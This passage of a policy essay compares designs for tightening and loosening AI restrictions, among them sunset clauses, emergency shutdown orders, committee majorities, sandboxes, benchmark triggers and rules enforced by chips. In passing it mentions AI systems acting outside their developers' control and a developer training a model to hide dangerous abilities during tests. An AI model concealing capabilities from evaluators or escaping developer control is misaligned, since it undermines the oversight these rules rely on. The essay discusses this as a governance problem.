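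The courts provided another way to weaken standards. The department had issued stricter standards for home furnaces and commercial water heaters in 2023, and an appeals court upheld them in November 2025. But the government then changed its position, and on 8 June 2026 the Supreme Court told the lower court to reconsider, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The order did not strike down the standards, but it suggests that an agency unable to repeal a rule may still weaken it by no longer defending it. In August, the Fifth Circuit ruled against the department's stricter 2024 standard for stoves because officials had wrongly skipped public comment, as Stempel (2026) reported.

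The administration is also trying to make future tightening harder. In July 2026, it proposed new procedures meant to "permanently end" the mandates (Department of Energy, *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates*, 2026). A consumer advocate called the procedures an "obstacle course of restrictions" (Walton, *DOE wants to ‘permanently end’ appliance efficiency requirements*, 2026). Manufacturers liked the idea of a more predictable process but did not want it to apply to standards already finalised (Walton, *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes*, 2026). They may already have paid to meet those standards, in which case a rollback would mainly help competitors that had not. A Senate bill would go further and allow the repeal of old standards (Dalban, *A New Bill Could Help Obstruct Future Energy Efficiency Standards*, September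 2026).

The clause has made it much harder for the department to weaken standards on its own, but it also gives opponents more reason to fight each new standard, since defeating one early is easier than removing it later. An AI law with the same clause would probably face the same resistance. It would also be more likely to preserve useless rules. An efficient refrigerator saves electricity for as long as it runs, but a safeguard required of AI models can become pointless once attackers find a way around it, and the regulator could not drop it.

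### What separated the successes from the failures

The ozone treaty worked best, and the appliance standards saved energy despite the fights over them. The computer limits failed at their main purpose. The Delaney Clause kept cancer-causing additives off the market, but it also banned a dye that the FDA considered safe.

| Rule | What it measured | Substitutes | Who could loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
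| Delaney Clause | Whether an additive caused cancer at any dose | Other dyes; fewer for some pesticides | Congress |
| Computer limits | Theoretical speed of one machine | Clusters of slower machines | The president, after 180 days and later 60 |
| Montreal Protocol | Amount of each chemical, weighted by ozone damage | Other chemicals for most uses | The parties, by a two-thirds vote if necessary |
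| Appliance standards | Energy or water use in a standard test | More efficient models | Congress |

The two more successful rules measured something close to the harm. The computer limits measured only the speed of single machines, so they were a poor guide to what a buyer could do with many of them. The Delaney Clause addressed a real harm but ignored its size. Training compute is closer to MTOPS than to tonnes of CFCs, because it indicates what a model might be able to do, not what damage it will cause.

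Substitutes helped some rules work by making them easier to obey, as when a refrigerator maker could switch to another coolant. They weakened other rules by giving people a way around them. A foreign weapons laboratory, for example, could link computers that the limit didn't cover to get the computing power it was supposed to be denied. A smaller AI model that matched a restricted one would undermine the restriction in the same way if it were just as dangerous.

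Having an easy way to loosen a rule was less decisive. The appliance clause gave the department no such option and still saved energy, while presidents raised the computer limit repeatedly without making the controls effective. The option mattered most when new knowledge showed that a rule was too strict, as happened with the Delaney Clause and pesticide residues. For CFCs and appliances, new information mostly supported tightening, because ozone loss was worse than expected and efficient products became cheaper. Those two rules therefore never had to be loosened in the way the Delaney Clause did, and their success is weak evidence that a rule that is hard to loosen would work for AI, where new evidence could support either loosening or tightening.

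## Which rule designs control how easily a rule tightens or loosens?

Suppose a company releases an AI model on 1 January and runs it on its own servers. On 1 February, testers find that the model can help novices break into hospital computers. On 1 August, the company demonstrates a safeguard that prevents this. Ideally, the law would restrict the model in early February and lift the restriction in early August.

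An ordinary US regulation would do neither. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) lists up to 90 days for the White House to review a draft, usually 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 days for a final review. Together these steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer the comments. An agency that started on 1 February could finish in late September, almost two months after the safeguard had removed the danger. If it began repealing the ban on 1 August, the repeal could take until late March, so the ban would be in force for six months when it was no longer useful.

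Agencies can skip the comment period for "good cause", such as an emergency. According to a 2012 government survey that Mark and Scher cite, agencies issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. But courts read this exception narrowly. A district court blocked the federal COVID-19 mask mandate on public transport partly because health officials had invoked the exception improperly.

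A bigger obstacle is that US agencies may lack legal authority to restrict the model at all. The Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency settles a question of major economic or political importance, and in 2024 courts stopped deferring to an agency's reading of its powers. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could require approval for advanced models in general. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order relied on export controls instead, and lawyers disagreed about whether they applied. Most of the designs below would therefore need new US legislation.

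The table takes each design through the test case. The vote counts and time limits are examples, and lawmakers could choose others.

| Design | Restricts the model | Frees the model | Who can block the restriction | Who can block the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month ban with a sunset clause | 1 February, if lawmakers act at once | 1 August | Lawmakers | Lawmakers, by renewing the ban |
| Six-month licence issued on 1 January | 1 July | When the regulator renews the licence | The regulator, by renewing early | The regulator |
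| Emergency order that lapses after 14 days unless a judge confirms it | 1 February | 15 February, or later if the judge confirms it | The official, then the judge | The judge |
| Committee of 15, with 8 votes to tighten and 10 to loosen | When 8 members agree | When 10 members agree | 8 members | 6 members |
| Supervised trial | 1 February | August, if the trial has time left | The supervisor | The supervisor |
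| Trigger set in advance | When the model fails a test | When the safeguard passes it | Whoever controls the test | Whoever controls the test |
| Rules built into chips | Between 1 February and 1 May | From 1 August | Any approver | Any approver |
| Ban with a condition for lifting it | 1 February, if lawmakers act at once | When the condition is met | Lawmakers | Whoever judges the condition |

### Expiry dates

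A rule with a sunset clause expires unless it is renewed, so by default a banned activity becomes legal and a licensed one has to stop. For example, the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994, and sales resumed in 2004 because Congress did not renew the ban.

Lawmakers can keep a permission from expiring just because an agency is slow to renew it. Under US administrative law, a company that applies in time to renew a licence for a continuing activity can generally carry on until the agency decides.

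The six-month ban in the table ends on the right day only by coincidence. If the safeguard had failed, the model would still have returned on 1 August unless lawmakers had voted to renew the ban. The six-month licence lets the company run a dangerous model for five months after the discovery, unless the regulator can revoke the licence early. A one-month licence would have lapsed on 1 February, but the company and the regulator would have to renew it every month, even for a harmless model.

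Expiry dates also invite lobbying. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), a study of temporary tax breaks, the law professor Rebecca Kysar argued that expiry dates let legislators collect donations each time a provision comes up for renewal. Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) was more favourable to temporary laws because they let legislators use what they learn after passing them. The two arguments are compatible. An expiry date makes legislators review a rule, but AI companies can spend far more on influencing that review than most people who might be harmed can.

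An expiry date does not guarantee that a rule will end. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act. In 2006, it made 14 of them permanent.

### Emergency orders that someone else must confirm

Some emergency powers let an official act immediately but limit how long the action lasts without further approval. Under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations, but these lapse seven days after being presented to Parliament unless both Houses approve them. In US federal courts, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but usually for no more than 14 days at first.

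An AI law could combine these ideas by letting an official stop a model for 14 days and then requiring a judge to review the evidence. Under such a rule, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its order against Anthropic by 26 June, four days before the department lifted the last restrictions.

A slow or deadlocked reviewer could let the model return before it is safe. This is a reason to prefer a judge, who has to rule, over a legislature, which may never hold a vote. The judge's order also needs an end date. If it began on 15 February and was renewed for three months at a time, it would run until 15 August, and the company would have to wait two weeks after demonstrating the safeguard unless it could ask for an earlier hearing.

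The federal AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, uses a different kind of review. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a company to slow or shut down a system capable of catastrophic harm. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to comply with such an order.

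According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an emergency order, and the secretary would have five days to decide. The company could also go to court within 60 days. Violations tied to an emergency order could cost it up to $20 million a day. The company would therefore have to start the challenge, and the secretary who issued the order would be the first to review it.

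These deadlines suit a dispute over whether the original order was justified. In the test case, the secretary would accept or reject the company's petition by about 8 February, almost six months before the safeguard existed, so the company would need another way to present its new evidence in August.

Short, reviewable orders may also be legally safer. Mark and Scher think courts could treat limits on releasing a model as a restraint on speech, although they doubt that the First Amendment protects model weights. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film licensing case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must be the one to go to court and that any restraint before the court rules must be brief. If judges applied this to AI, they would be more likely to uphold an order that lapsed unless the government defended it than an open-ended one.

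Congress might not grant any such power soon. Lieu wanted the bill passed before the newly elected Congress takes office in January (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). But Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### California's shutdown proposals

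California may be the first to act. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Saxena (2026) reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the state could use this power if a system posed an imminent danger and its developer could not or would not contain it.

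The containment condition gives the developer the first chance to act. If the company withdrew its model on 1 February, the state would have no reason to order a shutdown, but it could step in if the company refused. By 1 August the company could contain the danger, so the original grounds for the order would be gone. Legislators should specify whether the order then ends automatically. Otherwise the company might have to wait for an official to withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June.

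Newsom vetoed a bill containing a similar "kill switch" in 2024. He revived the idea in September 2026, amid alarm over AI systems that had acted outside their developers' control (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In late November, he asked legislators to pass the new proposals within 30 days, before he left office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*). An emergency power can be used quickly only after it has been created, and California is still considering this one more than two years after the veto.

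Newsom also wants the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. In December, Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI labs could use for this. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes the caps as "speed limits", and Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the state's emergency services office would adjust them every quarter.

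If the danger in the test case came from self-improvement, and the office adjusted the caps at the start of each quarter, it could tighten them in April and loosen them in October. That is slower than an emergency order but much faster than a new statute. But if the caps limit only the share of computing power a lab can use for self-improvement, the lab can use more by buying more chips. Under a 10 percent cap, a lab that went from 100,000 chips to 200,000 could use 20,000 of them for self-improvement instead of 10,000. Labs would also have a reason to classify research on new models as ordinary engineering.

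Other California proposals would restrict development for a limited time. A package of bills introduced on 7 December includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, a proposed ballot measure would create a commission that could delay some expansions of a model's capabilities, subject to time limits, and issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm. If a delay ends automatically, the commission can't keep a model off the market just by failing to reach a decision, but the company can also go ahead if the commission hasn't finished its tests in time.

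### Different majorities for tightening and loosening

Lawmakers can make a rule asymmetric by requiring more votes in one direction. In the table, 8 of 15 committee members can restrict the model, but lifting the restriction takes 10. Suppose 9 members vote for the restriction in February. In August, 9 members consider the safeguard good enough, which is one vote short, so the model stays off the market. If the committee needed 10 votes to tighten and 8 to loosen, 9 votes would have been too few to restrict the model in February but enough to lift a restriction in August.

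The choice of majorities matters only when experts are fairly evenly divided. If they all agree that the model is dangerous, and later that the safeguard works, both versions of the committee make the same decisions.

Even when tightening and loosening a rule require the same votes, one can be harder than the other. The United Nations Security Council needs nine votes, and no veto from its five permanent members, to impose sanctions. It normally needs the same to lift sanctions that have no expiry date. The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990 that lasted until 2003. Either the United States or Britain could therefore keep them in place even if every other member wanted to end them. The legal scholar David Caron called this a "reverse veto" in 1993.

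An expiry date removes the reverse veto. In May 2000, the Council imposed a 12-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which lapsed the following May because the Council did not extend it. A permanent member that wanted to keep the embargo could not have done so alone, while one that wanted to end it could have vetoed an extension. An international body that restricts AI would also have to choose between open-ended and expiring restrictions. The most cautious member with a veto would decide when open-ended restrictions end, while the least cautious could end expiring ones by vetoing their renewal.

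### Trials in regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test a product under official supervision for a limited time. The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI and lets the supervising authority suspend a test, temporarily or permanently, if the company cannot adequately reduce a significant risk. In the test case, the authority could stop the trial on 1 February, when only the trial's participants were using the model, and let it resume in August.

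The AI Act also allows companies to test some high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. They need approval, but if the authority does not reply within 30 days, the test can generally go ahead unless national law rules out approval by silence. A test can last six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. A test that started on 1 January would reach its limit on 1 July, a month before the safeguard was ready, so the company would have to extend the test to try the safeguard on real users. Companies cannot use these tests to get around the Act's bans.

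As the two-period example showed, a trial is useful only if the authority is willing to end it and keeping it small limits the possible harm. A trial can also turn into a long-term exemption. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules and renew them for up to ten years in total. Companies could build businesses around an exemption that long, which would make it harder to end.

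Sandboxes also don't restrict anything by themselves. If the law already lets a company release a model to everyone, the company has little reason to accept a supervised trial. It needs an incentive, such as an exemption from some requirements or a ban on release without a trial.

### Triggers written in advance

Legislators could decide how to respond to a danger before it appears. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes statutes that change automatically as AI develops. A trigger brings a requirement into force when a model reaches a certain benchmark, while a sliding scale makes requirements stricter as models become more capable. A decision tree sets out different laws for different outcomes. For example, if AI destroyed jobs, unemployment benefits would rise, and if it created them, workers might get better sick leave.

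Skladany would include future bans. AI can already propose biological agents that scientists then make and test in a laboratory. He suggests that legislators consider banning the full automation of this process beyond a certain point. The companies' if-then policies work similarly, but he considers them insufficient because they do not cover every developer, carry no penalties and leave companies to decide what is safe enough.

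For the test case, a statute might require a company to withdraw a model if novices using it succeed in more than 10 percent of a standard set of simulated attacks, and let the model return when they succeed in fewer than 1 percent. The model would leave the market soon after the failed test in February and return soon after the safeguard passed in August, without a new vote. The gap between the two thresholds prevents small variations in the results from repeatedly taking a model off the market and putting it back when the novices' success rate is near 10 percent.

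Triggers would let companies plan, because they would know in advance what each result meant. They would also let legislators act without first agreeing on how fast AI will improve. A legislator who thinks a dangerous capability is decades away loses little by voting for a ban that takes effect only if that capability appears.

But companies can game a trigger. A developer might train a model to hide dangerous abilities during the test, or repeat the test until the model passes. If a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of passing each time, it has a 65 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. An independent laboratory could prevent some of this by keeping the questions secret and counting every attempt. Companies would still have a reason to look for loopholes in the statute's wording, and AI could help them find some.

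A trigger also works only for dangers its drafters foresaw and can measure. Governments already publish unemployment figures, so a trigger for job losses would be fairly easy to write. A trigger based on a model's ability to manipulate people, one of Skladany's concerns, would need a test that most experts accept. Even a good test can become outdated, as METR's tasks did when the newest models could complete most of them. So officials would still need some power to act on dangers the statute did not describe.

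### Rules built into AI chips

States that do not trust one another may want hardware to enforce their agreement. In *Part III* of a series of reports on such hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a security processor that would make AI chips follow an agreed set of rules. They suggest a procedure for changing those rules by updating the processor's software.

A small group of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, would all have to sign each change. Each version of the rules would expire after a set time, such as three months, and a chip without a valid version would lock down. If the approvers could not agree on a new version, some fraction of them, such as a majority, could extend the current one.

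In the test case, the approvers might sign a stricter version on 1 February. A data centre that had updated its chips the day before could keep using the old rules until about the end of April. A looser version in August would probably spread faster, because owners would want to install it immediately. So tightening could take up to three months longer than loosening, even though both require the same signatures. The approvers could reduce the difference by making each version expire sooner. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest versions might last only a month, so that everyone gets corrections quickly. They suggest that later versions might also need to expire quickly if AI develops very fast.

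Requiring every approver's signature makes it hard for one group to use the rules against another, but new restrictions can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver accepts. Adding approvers protects better against abuse, but it slows agreement and makes it more likely that one of them will tolerate a great deal of risk. Once a restriction is in place, the same requirement lets any one approver block a proposal to loosen it. In August, a single approver who distrusted the safeguard could keep the model off the market, as long as a majority kept extending the existing rules.

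The power to extend rules is meant to prevent blackmail. Without it, any approver could threaten to let every chip lock down. An approver that had secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign, disabling its rivals' chips while its own kept working.

If one signature were enough to extend the rules, an approver could agree to a stricter version and then secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with only three approvers, two could threaten the third. Chips could also report which version they were using, but a state could hide some chips in a secret data centre and claim they had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest another possible remedy, a signing device that records what each approver has signed and will not produce conflicting versions.

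Aarne and Petrie also consider letting a supermajority change the rules. This would stop one risk-tolerant state from blocking a restriction, but a coalition could use it to slow down the type of chip that a rival relied on. Powerful states would therefore probably demand enough votes to block changes alone, which would bring back the veto. States might be more willing to accept being outvoted if their chips fell back on a basic set of rules instead of locking down. Those rules would always allow small computations, but Aarne and Petrie think building them into early hardware would be very hard.

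Another option is a ratchet that lets the rules become only more permissive. Aarne and Petrie note that the approvers could achieve this by not forcing anyone to update, since owners would install only the versions that gave them more freedom. Owners then wouldn't have to fear that a later version would impose abusive rules.

Aarne and Petrie reject this ratchet in many cases because they would rather start with fairly permissive rules and add restrictions if new evidence justifies them. With a ratchet, the approvers could not add new enforcement methods later or force owners to fix security flaws. In the test case, they could do nothing on 1 February unless the existing rules already restricted the model.

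Starting with a broad ban and loosening it later might be justified if a major incident convinced governments that advanced AI is dangerous, but nobody knew how dangerous. The first rules could ban every computing job above a moderate size, and later versions could add exceptions for types of work known to be safe. The restricted chips might first go to data centres that run approved models, and research would move to them gradually after a pause.

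Even then, a ratchet would make some mistakes permanent. If the approvers had mistakenly given the model in the test case an exception in January, they could not withdraw it in February. Aarne and Petrie also warn that better algorithms could eventually make jobs below the size limit dangerous. The ratchet would prevent the approvers from lowering the limit in response.

### Bans that end when a condition is met

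A ban can state conditions that must be met before it is lifted. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

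The statement is a few lines long and doesn't specify who would judge whether these conditions have been met, which a law would have to do. If the law left the judgment to a panel of scientists and required unanimity, one member could keep the ban in place indefinitely. If it required only a bare majority, the panel could lift the ban while many scientists still thought the technology unsafe. Requiring public support is also a problem, because public opinion might depend as much on trust in AI companies as on whether a safeguard worked.

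By contrast, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Congress could still repeal the ban, so the difference is mainly in who has to act. A developer who meets the condition in a conditional ban can ask for permission, while one facing a permanent ban has to persuade Congress to pass a new law.

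Some conditional bans apply to only one company. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. In such a case, a court would decide whether the condition had been met, but only for that developer.

Aaron Scher, Mark's co-author, also published a draft treaty in November 2025 with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would be monitored.

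The draft gives the coalition's technical body a role in revising these limits, so the parties would not need a new treaty for every change. They would probably need to lower the limits just to keep banning the same capabilities. If algorithms improved as quickly as in the compute-threshold example, the coalition would have to cut the limit to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years. A rule that made every change equally difficult would therefore weaken the ban over time.

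In September 2026, state legislators Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois proposed a voluntary agreement with a similar purpose. They asked leading AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up (Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026)). Independent third parties would verify compliance, and the agreement would not replace government action, according to the California State Senate. The agreement could start sooner than a treaty because no legislature would have to ratify it. But companies and verifiers could easily disagree about when safety research had caught up, and a company that wanted to speed up again could leave.
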